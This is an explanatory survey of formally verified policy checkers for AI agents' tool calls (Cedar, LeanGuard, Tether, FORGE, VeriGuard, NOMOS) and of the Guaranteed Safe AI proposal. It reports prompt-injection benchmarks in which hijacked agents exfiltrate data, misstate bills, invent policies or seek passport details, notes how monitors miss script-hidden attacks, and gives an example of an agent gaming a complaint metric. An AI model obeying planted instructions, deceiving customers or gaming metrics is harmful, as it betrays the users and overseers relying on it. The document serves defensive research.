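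Cedar ignores any rule that causes an error, for instance because a field is missing. This is safe for a permit rule but not for a forbid rule. If the order's age were missing, Cedar would ignore the 90-day rule, and the first rule would still permit the refund. Cedar's validator is meant to prevent this by checking the rules against a schema in advance, but its guarantee holds only for requests that fit the schema.

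Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues (2024), in *How We Built Cedar*, explain that the team wrote Cedar twice. One version is a model in Lean, 1,673 lines long, which serves as the specification. Another 5,714 lines of Lean prove properties of the model, including these:

- If any forbid rule matches, Cedar refuses the request.
- If no permit rule matches, Cedar refuses the request.
- The order of the rules makes no difference to the decision.
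- Cedar can skip rules that don't apply to a request without changing the decision.
- A rule that passes the validator never causes a type error.
- Every function in the model finishes.

The other version, the engine that customers use, is 15,693 lines of Rust and has no proof. The team considered running the Lean version, but Lean had few libraries and few experienced programmers, and engineers would have had to debug the C code that Lean generates. Tools for verifying Rust directly could not yet handle a program like theirs.

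The team therefore compares the two versions by random testing. Every day, a program generates millions of combinations of rules, data and requests, runs both versions on them, and reports any difference. The model is fast enough for this, with a median decision time of 6 microseconds, compared with 10 for the Rust engine.

Work on the proofs revealed four bugs in the validator, including one that could make it run forever. Random testing had missed that bug because it was so unlikely to generate an input that triggered it. Tests found 21 others:

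| What the tests compared or checked | Bugs found |
|---|---|
| Decisions of the Rust engine and the Lean model | 6 |
| Results of the Rust and Lean validators | 4 |
| Whether printing a rule and parsing it again gives the same rule | 6 |
| Whether the code formatter preserves rules and comments | 2 |
| Whether validated rules ever cause type errors | 3 |

Some of the differences were mistakes in the model, such as rejecting certain valid IPv6 addresses. The two versions also disagreed about string length, which can mean the number of bytes, character codes or visible characters. The team removed the string-length feature before release. A proof about the model alone would not have revealed either problem.

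Cedar's parsers are 4,114 lines of Rust and have no Lean model. Disselkoen and colleagues write that Lean had no library for generating parsers and that it was unclear what they could prove about one. They tested whether printing a rule and parsing it back gives the same rule, which is close to what EverParse proves for binary formats. The tests found six bugs, four in the parser and two in the code that prints rules. One made the parser misread the patterns that rules use to match text.

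The tests missed other parser bugs. The parser crashed on some malformed rules and accepted others, but the round-trip test starts from valid rules and never produces malformed ones. A separate test with random bytes found no bugs. Administrators normally write the rules, so a crash here is less serious than in a parser that reads an attacker's messages. A misreading could still do damage, because even a correct engine would then enforce a different rule from the one the administrator wrote.

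### Cedar in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore

In March 2026, AWS made Cedar policies generally available in AgentCore, its platform for running agents. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) describes a gateway that intercepts traffic between agents and tools and checks each request before allowing access. Once a customer attaches a policy, the gateway blocks everything the policy doesn't permit. It also hides from the agent any tool that the policy would never permit.

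AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* distinguishes between facts from the user's login, which the model can't change, and arguments in the tool call, which the model generates. One example policy permits bulk discounts only for platinum customers who order at least 50 items. It takes the customer's tier from the login and the quantity from the tool call. Another forbids refunds more than 90 days after the order date, and takes that date from the tool call. Unless another component checks the date, this policy works only if the model supplies it correctly.

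Cedar has no loops, so AWS can translate rules into logical formulas and analyse them with a solver. The analysis can find rules that never match, such as one that requires a customer to be both gold and platinum. It can also show how an edit changes what the rules allow. In AWS's example, the shop refuses discounts on limited-edition products, and an administrator limits this refusal to orders of more than 200 items. The new rule allows a discount on 73 limited-edition items, which the old rule refused, even though the extra condition makes it look stricter. The analysis can detect this change, but it can't determine which version the shop wanted.

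According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, the checks cover every action that goes through the gateway. AWS's descriptions don't explain how the gateway parses a tool call or how it ensures that the tool's server reads the same values.

Cedar judges each request separately, so the shop's rules would allow thirty small refunds to the same person. In August 2026, AWS released Dogwood, which extends Cedar with rules about earlier calls. The shop could use such a rule to forbid a second refund to the same customer within 24 hours. AWS's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action* announces rules of this kind for AgentCore, along with limits on how often an agent can make calls. InfoQ (2026) reports that the developers also plan rules about what must eventually happen and about handoffs between agents.

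### LeanGuard's admission rule

Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, present a checker whose rules are themselves Lean programs. It decides on each tool call from a context *c*, which consists of the call, evidence from the shop's own systems and the history of earlier events:

```
allow(c)   exactly when   at least one permit holds in c
                          and every requirement holds in c
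                          and no forbid holds in c
                          and no relevant rule causes an error in c
```

For a refund, the permit could allow the support agent to use the refund tool. The requirements could be that the order belongs to the logged-in customer, the agent has looked it up, nobody has refunded it yet, and the customer has confirmed the refund.

The last line of the admission rule handles missing facts. If the shop's refund records are unavailable, LeanGuard treats this as an error and refuses the call, whereas Cedar would ignore the rule that failed. A checker that treated unavailable records as empty would treat the order as not yet refunded.

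Rules can refer to the past with three operators. `PREVIOUS` means something was true at the previous event, `ONCE` means it happened at some earlier point, and `SINCE` means a condition has held since a particular event. Suppose the agent looks up an order, the customer then returns half of it, and the agent requests a full refund. The requirement "the agent has looked up the order" is met, but "the order has not changed since the agent looked it up" is not. A rule can also set a time limit or be limited to events about the same order.

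Sankar and colleagues use a Lean library for linear temporal logic to define what these rules mean, separately from the program that evaluates them. This logic normally describes the future, so they list the history with the newest event first, and moving forward through the list means going back in time. `ONCE` then becomes the standard operator "eventually", and `SINCE` becomes "until".

LeanGuard's main theorem is that, for every policy and context, if LeanGuard returns "allow", the context satisfies the separately defined admission rule. LeanGuard also has a proof of the converse for the evaluator, so the evaluator doesn't refuse calls that the policy admits. Lean checks the proofs when someone builds the policy, and no call needs a new proof while the agent is running.

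The theorem would also hold for a policy that permitted everything. It assumes that the evidence is correct. Sankar and colleagues trust a component called the adapter to read the shop's systems, validate the call's arguments and derive the facts for the rules. They also assume that every important call passes through LeanGuard.

### Consent records and repeated actions

LeanGuard ties each customer confirmation to the exact action, its arguments, the state of the order and the details the customer saw. A confirmation can be used only once, and the customer can revoke it. If the customer approves a refund of $25, the agent can't use that approval to refund $2,500 or to pay the $25 twice.

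An agent might also repeat a payment, such as a refund, because the first attempt timed out. Before a tool runs, LeanGuard records that it is about to send the call. If the outcome remains unknown, LeanGuard doesn't resend the call automatically, and a rule can count the refund as already used.

The theorem covers whether a matching, unused consent record exists, but not whether the customer agreed. In the experiments, a separate language model read the conversation and acted as the confirmation screen. It made some mistakes, including an approval that left out the customer's payment limit. A real confirmation button would avoid this problem if it showed the right details and the agent couldn't press it.

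### What LeanGuard prevented

Sankar and colleagues tested LeanGuard with five Qwen models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. In one benchmark, τ²-bench, simulated customers bring the agent retail, airline and telecom problems. The team wrote 45 rules for the agent's 43 tools and ran 278 tasks with each model.

Without LeanGuard, the agents carried out at least 33 calls that the policy forbids, in 28 of 1,390 conversations. The number could be higher because the team couldn't check consent afterwards. With LeanGuard, the agents necessarily carried out none, because it blocks exactly the calls that this comparison counts as forbidden.

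The agents completed 72.7% of the tasks without LeanGuard and 68.9% with it. When LeanGuard also told the agents which rule a call had broken, they completed 70.9%, and the remaining difference from running without LeanGuard could be due to chance. Completion fell most on retail tasks, by 7.9 percentage points even with these explanations.

A second benchmark, DTap, contains prompt injection attacks. For this test, the team gave the agents permission to read customers' records and public data but not to change anything:

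| Outcome on DTap | Without LeanGuard | With LeanGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Direct attacks that succeeded | 57.9% | 5.9% |
| Indirect attacks that succeeded | 22.3% | 3.8% |
| Legitimate tasks completed | 53.1% | 12.5% |
| Legitimate telecom tasks completed | 75.1% | 75.3% |

Agents kept their success rate in telecom because legitimate tasks there rarely require them to change anything. Direct attacks there fell from 55.1% to 2.4%. In travel, finance and law, the agents completed no legitimate tasks because they couldn't make bookings, trades or case notes. In medicine, LeanGuard also refused to let the agent register patients, which accounts for about half of all the legitimate tasks that agents lost.

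An agent that can't change anything is fairly safe under almost any checker. The DTap figures therefore show that LeanGuard enforces a read-only rule, but not how well it would separate harmful changes from useful ones. The benchmark also left more than 3,000 of the conversations unscored, mostly for technical reasons.

LeanGuard allowed no changes in any of the 289 attacks that still succeeded, and in 158 of them it allowed no tool calls. The agent did the harm through false statements in its reply, which a checker of tool calls cannot stop. For example, it misstated a bill, invented a company policy or asked for passport details under a false pretext. When success depended only on the text of the reply, attacks on customer service and travel agents succeeded 41.0% of the time without LeanGuard and 30.2% with it.

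Sankar and colleagues also tried to repair refused calls automatically. A search in Lean looks for a small change to the arguments and proves that the policy would allow the new call. It found one for 88 of 252 calls with unsuitable arguments, usually in about two milliseconds. In 64 cases, the repair changed the refund's destination to the original payment method. They ran this search only on recorded conversations, so no agent has used the repairs yet.

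### Tether and the effects of a command

LeanGuard refuses general shell commands because it can't work out what they will do. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) instead runs the command first and then decides whether to keep its effects. Most of the team works at Google or Google DeepMind.

Suppose the agent runs `rm "$EXPORTS"/*.tmp`. The shell fills in the folder and file names, but `rm` deletes the files only in a temporary layer on top of the real file system. Tether records the program's system calls (its requests to the operating system) and translates them into 11 abstract actions, such as read, copy, delete and upload. If the policy allows every resulting action, Tether applies the changes to the real files. Otherwise it discards the changes. A proxy holds outgoing network requests until the policy allows them.

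Every file has a confidentiality label, which can be Public, Internal, Sensitive or Secret in ascending order. A second label marks it as Trusted or Untrusted. Suppose the shop's customer list is Sensitive, its weekly report is Public, and a rule allows only Public files to leave the company:

```
upload report.txt                     allowed
copy customers.csv to report.txt      allowed
upload report.txt                     refused
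```

The first and third commands are identical, so a checker that looked only at the command would treat them alike. Tether refuses the third because copying passed the Sensitive label on to the report. The label would still follow the list if the agent first copied it through ten other files. Sistla and colleagues found that Dogwood, which keeps a log of events instead of labels, needs either a separate rule for each length of copy chain or one broad rule that also blocks harmless uploads.

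The agent's own context has a label too, which rises to match whatever the agent reads. For labels, ⊔ means the higher of two, so reading a file changes the context's label like this:

```
new context label = old context label ⊔ label of the file
```

### Seven properties for sequences of any length

Tether's central theorem concerns the 24 rules that the team used in its experiments. For every starting state and every finite sequence of allowed actions, seven properties hold:

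- If the agent starts without Secret data, such data never enters its context.
- After seeing Sensitive, Secret or Untrusted data, the agent can't gain administrator privileges.
- The agent can't change protected system files, apart from listed exceptions.
- After seeing Sensitive, Secret or Untrusted data, it can't change protected files that a task would otherwise let it edit, except for caches.
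- Secret data stays on the local network, and Sensitive data reaches only that network and the application's own services.
- No data reaches a blocked host.
- If the policy lists permitted hosts, the agent can contact only those, the local network and the application's services.

Part of the first property is that the context's label never rises above Sensitive, which can be proved for action sequences of any length. The label starts no higher than Sensitive. Only reading a file and receiving data from the network can raise it, and the policy allows these actions only if the source's label is also no higher than Sensitive. The context then takes the higher of the two labels, so the limit still holds after each action, and therefore after any number of them.

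The team used a language model to search for the proofs, and Lean checked them. If a property is false, the model can look for a sequence of allowed actions that violates it, which helps the policy writer find the gap.

All seven properties are about abstract actions, and the code that infers those actions from system calls hasn't been proved correct. If it overlooked one way of copying a file, the copy wouldn't get the original's label. Sistla and colleagues therefore generated chains of file operations, carried them out in many ways, and compared the inferred labels with the correct ones. This fuzzing and attacks by another AI agent exposed gaps, which the team fixed. Users also have to trust the operating system's kernel, the software for tracing and isolation, the network proxy, and Lean's compiler.

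When the trace doesn't show whether data moved from one place to another, Tether assumes it did. If a program reads one file and then writes another, Tether treats the second as containing data from the first. A search through every file on a computer therefore counts as reading any secret files, even if the agent never sees their contents.

### Tether on coding benchmarks

The team replayed recorded sessions from two benchmarks of coding and system administration. Tether blocked all 344 attacks within its scope, but it also blocked 74 of 1,590 harmless sessions (4.7%). In 50 of those 74, the agent had edited a protected file without being asked to, so an organization might want a warning anyway.

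For comparison, the team tested Auto Mode, in which a language model reviews the commands of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. It blocked 91.6% of the attacks and 9.7% of the harmless sessions. With Tether's policy in its instructions, those figures fell to 89.2% and 3.5%. Unlike Tether, it missed attacks hidden inside scripts, because the command line didn't show what the scripts would do.

The perfect score is weaker evidence about new attacks, because the team refined its policy by repeatedly testing it on sessions from these benchmarks. The score's scope also excludes background processes and databases, whose effects Tether can't follow yet, although it can block them entirely. Some attacks, such as a malicious change to code that the agent is supposed to edit, break no rule about data or files. Sistla and colleagues estimate that 28% of the remaining sessions in one benchmark, and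 22% in the second, can be judged only by examining their content.

### FORGE and the origins of an action

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes FORGE, first called PCAS, which records every message, tool call and tool result as an event in a graph and draws an arrow from each event to later ones that may depend on it. The graph can show that an email may have influenced an agent's refund request, whereas a plain log shows only that the agent read the email first. The graph also works for several agents running at once, when the order of entries in a log may mean little.

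The rules are in Datalog, a language for deriving facts from other facts. Suppose a stranger's email contains planted instructions, and the shop's agent reads it, opens a customer's record and then tries to send an email to an outside address. These rules block the outgoing email:

```
Tainted(e)   :- UntrustedInput(e).
Tainted(e)   :- DependsOn(e, d), Tainted(d).
HasSecret(e) :- SensitiveInput(e).
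HasSecret(e) :- DependsOn(e, d), HasSecret(d).
Deny(a)      :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).
```

The symbol `:-` means "if", and a comma means "and". By the second line, an event is tainted if it depends on a tainted event. FORGE applies this rule repeatedly, so taint spreads from the stranger's email through any number of steps. Secrecy spreads from the customer's record in the same way. The outgoing email depends on both, so the last line denies it. Evaluation of the Datalog rules themselves always finishes and gives a single answer.

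Palumbo and colleagues guarantee that an action never runs if the policy denies it. They argue this from the system's design instead of proving it in a proof assistant. The guarantee assumes that FORGE intercepts every relevant action before it takes effect, and that the facts FORGE receives correctly describe what happened. A tool that opens its own network connection can violate the first assumption, and a missing arrow in the graph violates the second. Extra arrows are safe, but can block harmless actions.

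On τ²-bench, FORGE raised the average success rate on airline tasks from 74.7% to 81.5% and on retail tasks from 86.3% to 87.4%. The agent receives an explanation with each refusal and can correct its mistake. Success rates fell slightly with LeanGuard on the same benchmark, but the results are hard to compare because Palumbo and colleagues used stronger models, such as Claude Opus 4.5, and wrote different rules.

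In a medical system with several agents, prompt instructions failed to prevent 40 unauthorised requests for drug data in 15 runs. FORGE prevented all such requests, and the system still answered correctly in all 15 runs, five for each of three questions.

FORGE's cost is clearest on AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection. Each defence in this table also repeats the user's original request after every batch of tool results:

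| Defence on AgentDojo | Legitimate tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated request only | 83.7% | 14.1% |
| A language model preselects the tools | 73.4% | 3.1% |
| FORGE with rules about each argument's origin | 62.5% | 0.9% |
| FORGE with strict information-flow rules | 33.2% | 0.6% |

The strict rules block any consequential action once the agent has read untrusted text. The rules about origin depend on whether the user requested the action and where its target came from, so they can allow a payment even after the agent has read a suspicious email. They let the agent complete almost twice as many tasks as the strict rules do, with a small increase in successful attacks. But the agent still fails to complete about a quarter of the tasks it would complete without the rules, which is a lot for a shop whose customers expect an answer.

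FORGE's decisions took less than a millisecond in the τ²-bench measurements. Most of the delay comes from the extra steps an agent takes after a refusal.

### VeriGuard and the model that fills in the arguments

VeriGuard, which researchers at Google presented in 2025, formally verifies the policy's code. Before the agent starts work, a language model writes a function that decides whether an action is allowed, and a verification tool proves that the function meets stated conditions. At run time, however, a language model must still map the agent's data to the function's arguments.

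Suppose the tool proves that the function never approves a refund above the price the customer paid. The agent requests $2,500 for a $40 lamp, but the model passes the amount to the function as $25. The function correctly approves $25, and the payment system sends $2,500. A verified parser could extract an amount or an order number from a typed field without a model, but facts in a conversation, such as whether the customer has threatened legal action, have no grammar to verify a parser against.

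### Which input parsers have a proof

None of the guarantees above covers the code that turns a model's text into a tool call. But FORGE intercepts calls just before the tool runs, so it should receive the same arguments as the tool. This avoids a parser disagreement between the two, though a payment system further on could still parse the arguments differently.

| System | What its developers proved | What users have to trust | Is the input parser verified? |
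|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Properties of a Lean model, for any set of rules | That the Rust engine matches the model, which tests support | No. Tests cover the policy parser, and the developers describe no proof for the parsing of requests |
| AgentCore | Nothing beyond Cedar's own proofs, though a solver analyses each policy | The gateway, the login service and the facts in each request | AWS doesn't say |
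| LeanGuard | Its decisions match a separate definition of the rules | The adapter, the consent records and the policy | The paper doesn't mention a verified parser, and the adapter that validates arguments is trusted |
| Tether | Seven properties of one policy, for sequences of any length | The inference of actions from system calls, the kernel, the sandbox and the proxy | No. Unverified code interprets system calls and network requests, and fuzzing tests it |
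| FORGE | No machine-checked theorem; the guarantee follows from the design under two assumptions | The interception of actions, the event graph and the Datalog engine | Correct input facts are an assumption |
| VeriGuard | The policy's code meets its stated conditions | The conditions, and the model that supplies the arguments | No. A language model does this work |

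## Where specifications come from, and whether harm can be specified

A proof takes its specification as given, so a verified checker can still enforce rules that the shop never wanted. This is a specification error. A specification that is too loose lets bad requests through, and one that is too strict blocks good ones. No proof can rule out either mistake, because the specification has to be compared with an English document, an old program or an idea in somebody's head.

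Errors in a specification are easiest to find for message formats, where engineers can usually compare the specification with a published standard and working software. Errors in permissions are harder to find, since the only source may be a policy written for human employees. For harm, people disagree about what the word covers.

### Formats: standards, old code and 3DGen

To describe an existing format in 3D, engineers read the documents and the old code and write tests. Ramananandro notes that they must also make the description strict enough for security without breaking what already works. Small mistakes are easy to make. Suppose the shop sends $25.00 as two bytes, `09 C4`, highest byte first. The correct 3D type is `UINT16BE`. If the author writes `UINT16`, which expects the lowest byte first, the verified parser will read $501.85.

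Fakhoury, Kuppe and colleagues (2024), in *3DGen*, had AI agents draft the descriptions instead. Their system uses three agents based on GPT-4:

- A domain expert reads the standard, explains the format and criticises drafts.
- A developer, which has the 3D manual, writes the description.
- A planner runs EverParse's tools on each draft and reports errors to the other two.

Once a draft compiles, the planner runs the resulting parser on test packets and reports any that it classifies wrongly. The agents had up to 15 rounds of corrections per attempt, and five attempts per protocol. Some of the test packets were real, and a companion tool, 3DTestGen, generated 200 more from an early draft by using Z3 to find inputs that follow each branch of the description. The researchers used Wireshark, a network analyser, to label each packet as valid or invalid.

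They tried 20 internet protocols:

| Result | Protocols |
|---|---|
| At least one draft agreed with Wireshark on every test | UDP, IPv4, IGMP, DHCP, DCCP, ARP, NTP, NBNS, NSH |
| At least one draft passed, but only after the researchers corrected the labels | TCP, IPv6, ICMP, Ethernet, VXLAN, GRE, TPKT, TFTP, RTP, PPP, OSPFv3 |

For most of the 11 protocols in the second row, Wireshark accepted packets that the standard rules out. The GRE standard, for example, requires a version number of zero, but Wireshark doesn't enforce this, probably because it uses the same code for a variant with version one. For IPv6, Wireshark instead rejected some packets with valid outer headers because it also checked the packet inside. Two of the researchers relabelled the tests by hand, using the standards as a guide. The final score of 20 out of 20 therefore depended on people correcting the labels after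 seeing which drafts failed.

EverParse's developers had already described seven of these protocols by hand, and comparing their descriptions with 3DGen's revealed mistakes in both. For IPv6 and Ethernet, Z3 proved that the two versions accept the same packets. For UDP, ICMP and VXLAN, the handwritten descriptions were wrong. One lacked a condition on the length and the other two each had a field that was too short, and the developers have since corrected all three. For TCP and IPv4, 3DGen's drafts accepted packets they should have rejected. The IPv4 draft left out conditions on two length fields because no test packet violated them. The agents added these conditions after the researchers generated new tests from the handwritten description, but this method works only if someone has already written a correct description.

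Eight protocols had several drafts that passed the tests, and for seven of them the drafts did not all accept the same packets. One ARP draft accepted any amount of extra data after the message, a case no test had covered. Fakhoury and colleagues suggest that users could prefer the stricter draft. This is a sensible default for a gatekeeper, though a strict parser can block a lot of real traffic, as VUPER did with one phone operator's messages.

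GPT-4 is far behind the models of late 2026, so newer agents would probably need fewer attempts. But a better model's faulty description would still pass a test suite that lacks the packet needed to expose the fault. Ramananandro describes another project, AutoParse, in which agents gather scattered parsing code into one function, infer a 3D description from it and replace the function with verified code. If the tests treat the old function as correct, the new description can inherit its mistakes.

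### Refunds "in reasonable cases"

Suppose the shop's employee handbook says that staff may give refunds "in reasonable cases". An experienced employee can work with that, but a policy engine needs something like this:

```
allow refund(order, amount) if
    order.customer == logged_in_customer
    and days_since_delivery(order) <= 30
    and already_refunded(order) + amount <= paid(order)
    and (amount <= 5000 or employee_approved(order, amount))
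    and confirmed(order, amount)
```

Each line settles a question that the handbook left open. If a customer orders a lamp on 1 March, receives it on 20 March and complains on 10 April, 21 days have passed since delivery but 40 since the order. This rule allows the refund, but would refuse it if it counted from the order date. Someone must also decide whether `paid` includes shipping, and whether the $50 limit applies to each refund or to each customer.

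The rule does not require the lamp to be broken, because the shop has no record of that except the customer's word. The shop could ask for a photo, but a person or a model would have to judge it. So the rule allows a refund for an undamaged lamp. It also refuses one to a customer who was in hospital until day 31. The shop can add exceptions for cases it thinks of, or send unusual ones to an employee, who would have to decide what is reasonable.

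Even a clause that sounds precise can have two readings. The airline policy in the benchmark τ²-bench requires an agent to get the user's confirmation before it changes a booking, but it is unclear whether one yes to a list of three changes covers all three. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) scored the same recorded conversations both ways. It found that 66.3% of an unprotected agent's changes broke the policy if every change needed its own yes, and 36.8% did if one yes covered the whole list.

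### Translating a policy into Cedar

Companies have many pages of such policies, and translating them by hand is slow. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) describes a pipeline that produces Cedar rules from an agent's instructions, its tool descriptions and written policies. A program turns the tool descriptions into a Cedar schema, and then a language model, Gemini 3 Pro, drafts the rules. Cedar's tools check the draft for syntax errors, mismatches with the schema, conflicting rules and rules that have no effect. A smaller Gemini model judges whether the draft matches the original text. If either check finds a problem, Gemini 3 Pro gets the feedback and tries again.

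Mondl and colleagues tested the pipeline on MedAgentBench, in which agents work with electronic medical records. The benchmark has no safety policy, but an earlier team had written one with 88 rules and hand-coded checks for 23 of them. Mondl and colleagues report that their Cedar rules cover substantially more of the 88, without giving a number. In their logs, 15 rules derived from the policy text blocked at least one call. Another 14 came from the earlier team's code, which a second model had transcribed into Cedar.

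Mondl and colleagues replayed recorded sessions through the rules to count how many would have been blocked. Among ordinary sessions in which the agent tried to change a record, the rules blocked between 94% and 100%, depending on the setup, about the same as the 100% they blocked among sessions with adversarial prompts. The two rules that fired most often require the agent to restate the patient's details and to get confirmation before any change. The recorded agents had not been working under these rules, so a live agent might learn to comply. The study did not measure whether agents could still do their jobs.

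The paper also says that sessions without an attempted change cannot be blocked, but by its own figures, the rules in one setup blocked 173 ordinary sessions, only 79 of which included an attempted change. The results show that the pipeline can produce many enforceable rules, but give little reason to think that those rules are the right ones.

### The defects that NOMOS found

Yu and colleagues looked for errors in the translation. Their compiler, NOMOS, splits a policy into clauses and uses a 26-billion-parameter language model to match each clause to a fixed list of conditions and to the tools it should govern. NOMOS repeats the matching five times and keeps the rules that most runs agree on. An ordinary program then checks each candidate rule against the tools' published schemas, without a solver or a proof assistant.

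The written policies were not at fault. The defects came from the model's translation, and many of the candidate rules could not have worked as written:

| Defect | Example | Airline (79 candidates) | Retail (53 candidates) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rule blocks the tool that would satisfy it | The agent must identify the customer before using the tool that identifies customers | 0 | 4 |
| The rule demands confirmation for a tool that only reads | The customer must approve a look at the flight status | 5 | 0 |
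| The rule needs an argument that the tool doesn't have | A rule about insurance applies to the tool for changing flights | 8 | 1 |
| No tool can ever satisfy the condition | The agent must log the customer in, but has no tool for that | 5 | 0 |
| The rule covers every tool and cannot be narrowed | A rule about compensation applies to all tools | 11 | 2 |
| Total | | 29 (37%) | 7 (13%) |

After repairs, rejections and the removal of duplicates, ten airline rules and five retail rules remained. In a separate run without the checks, eight of 14 airline rules and three of five retail rules could not work. One of the retail rules would have halted every conversation. A larger commercial model made two of the same kinds of mistake, including a rule that would have refused every call to any of the 14 airline tools.

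Some rules work but enforce the wrong requirement. In a telecom policy, the clause "always check that the bill is overdue before sending a payment request" became a ban on payment requests while a bill is overdue, which is the only time the company should send one. The rule passed every structural check, but Yu and colleagues found the error by replaying old conversations. In those where the agent had completed its task, the rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests.

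With the NOMOS rules, the share of changes that broke the airline policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6%, and in retail from 30.8% to 6.9%. About half of the remaining retail violations involved two clauses that the compiler had never turned into rules. On the AgentDojo benchmark's banking tasks, for which the team wrote the policy itself, no attack succeeded. But on AgentDojo's workplace-chat tasks, agents completed 14.3% of legitimate work, down from 90.5%, because that work often involves people and links that the user never named.

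These checks remove rules that can't function and flag some that block normal work. They can't show that a rule means the same as its clause, so someone who knows the business still has to read the rules. Sankar and colleagues did this when they corrected LeanGuard's rules by hand.

### A gatekeeper with a model of the world

Every rule so far concerns the request and the shop's records. A shop may care more about results, such as losing no more than $500 a month to false claims. To check a refund against that limit, a gatekeeper needs a model of how customers behave.

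*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes this approach for AI systems in general. It has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, including what is uncertain. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof that the AI's output meets the specification according to the world model, or a bound on the probability that it fails to. In a comment on the proposal, Steve Omohundro, one of its co-authors, explains that the AI can be as complicated as its makers like, because it has to supply a proof with each solution and the gatekeeper only has to check that proof, which takes little computation.

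In the shop's case, suppose that in the world model, at most a tenth of the money refunded goes to false claims. A cap of $5,000 a month on all refunds then guarantees that the shop loses no more than $500 a month to false claims. If word spreads that the agent grants refunds easily and the share rises to a fifth, the shop can lose $1,000. The proof is still correct, but the model it relies on is no longer accurate. Dalrymple and colleagues raise the same difficulty for tests of driverless cars, since people may drive more aggressively around the cars once they are used to them.

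The proposal covers existing research plans, including Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple was its first director, and its original thesis came out in early 2024, before the proposal. The programme has since changed course twice. According to ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), the programme cancelled an £18 million plan for a dedicated machine-learning team in November 2025 because Dalrymple expected ordinary commercial models to gain many of the needed abilities anyway. The money went to tools for modelling and verification.

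ARIA then dropped a planned second round of applications in areas such as energy and supply chains and turned to cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* explains that rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. If anyone can use a powerful model directly, a gatekeeper around one company's model offers less protection. Nora Ammann, now the programme's director, adds in its May 2026 thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become "less likely". Dalrymple advises the programme, which ends in late 2027.

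According to its funding page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme now invites teams to build security software with machine-checked proofs, and a separate team will try to break what they build. ARIA still funds theory for modelling physical systems, and earlier application projects could run to their planned end. But the programme's main demonstrations will now involve software, which is easier to specify than a power grid or a hospital.

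### The dispute over the world model

Critics doubt that anyone can build an adequate world model, because the world is too complex and small errors in a model can grow quickly. Andrew Dickson, who wrote one of the main critiques, also objected that supporters promise a failure rate of zero. Martinez Suñe replied that the specification may contain probabilities, so the guarantee can be a limit on risk.

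Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) answers that a model can be incomplete and still be reliable. For example, it doesn't have to predict an exact temperature if it correctly predicts that the temperature will stay below 50 degrees. Engineers call such a model a sound overapproximation, because it includes every outcome that could happen and probably some that couldn't. A monitor can also compare the model's predictions with events and switch to a safer mode when they diverge.

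However, a model can be sound but useless. If the shop's model allows for any share of claims to be false, the shop can guarantee a low loss only by refunding almost nothing. One critic, who had attended the workshop where the proposal took shape, called it "risible" to claim that useful models of this kind are feasible. Another commenter asked how anyone would build such a model of human psychology. Ammann largely concedes the point about people. The approach suits fields with well-understood science, such as power grids and supply chains, but is a poor fit for chatbots or anything that depends on what particular individuals do.

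Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI can be dangerous only if it can make complicated plans that work, so if such an AI is possible, an accurate world model must be possible too. This doesn't quite follow, because the AI's knowledge might not take a form that people can inspect, and they expect a trade-off between accuracy and readability in models of human behaviour. Their stronger argument is that every method of making AI safe depends on assumptions about the world, and a formal model at least makes those assumptions explicit, so people can challenge them.

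### Defining harm

The proposal acknowledges that "harm" is vague and that people will disagree about borderline cases. Formal definitions exist, but each needs a point of comparison. Ammann's thesis mentions limits on the probability of a harmful outcome compared with doing nothing. By that standard, an agent that refuses to refund a customer for a broken lamp causes no harm, although the refusal is harmful when compared with what the shop owes the customer.

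A simpler measure can stand in for harm, but it may stop working once an AI optimises for it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. If the shop measures harm to customers by the number of complaints, an agent can improve the figure by making complaints harder to file. Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that a specification may need to be highly accurate to stay reliable when used with a capable AI, which weakens the case for rough substitutes.

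Supporters reply that a gatekeeper often doesn't need a general definition of harm, because it can use a narrow rule that is stricter than necessary. In the debate over machines that make DNA, for example, critics argued that nobody can predict whether a sequence is dangerous without simulating a whole human body. Ammann suggests blocking any sequence that might help a virus enter human cells, and accepts that this would also block some useful gene therapies. Omohundro would have a biosafety board approve a list of safe sequences and let the machine make only those.

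The approved list is easy to specify because it leaves the judgement to the board, much as the refund rule leaves large refunds to an employee. This works well when the permitted actions are few and change slowly, but it doesn't help much with a general assistant, whose users ask for new things every day.

Ammann also points out that most other approaches to AI safety require people to specify what they want from the AI too, often less openly. Outsiders can check a written specification for gaps, and AI can help by finding cases that the specification handles badly. This is a good argument for writing specifications down, but it doesn't show that anyone can write an adequate one for harm.

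### Harm from many actions

Small errors in a world model add up over many actions. In Dalrymple and colleagues' formula, if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan proved safe over *n* steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)*ⁿ*. With ε = 0.001, the guaranteed probability of safety is about 99% for ten steps but only about 37% for 1,000.

Ammann proposes making guarantees for short periods and renewing them. In one design, an advanced controller runs a system only while a simpler backup could still bring it back to safety, so the verifier needs to check only a couple of steps ahead. This works well for a machine that can slow down or stop, but less well for payments, because a backup controller can't recover money once it has reached a dishonest customer's account.

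Some properties hold over any number of actions, such as the seven that Tether's developers proved or a monthly cap on refunds. But someone has to think of the relevant total first. If customers gradually learn that they can get refunds without evidence, the change can't be traced to any single refund or seen in any database record.

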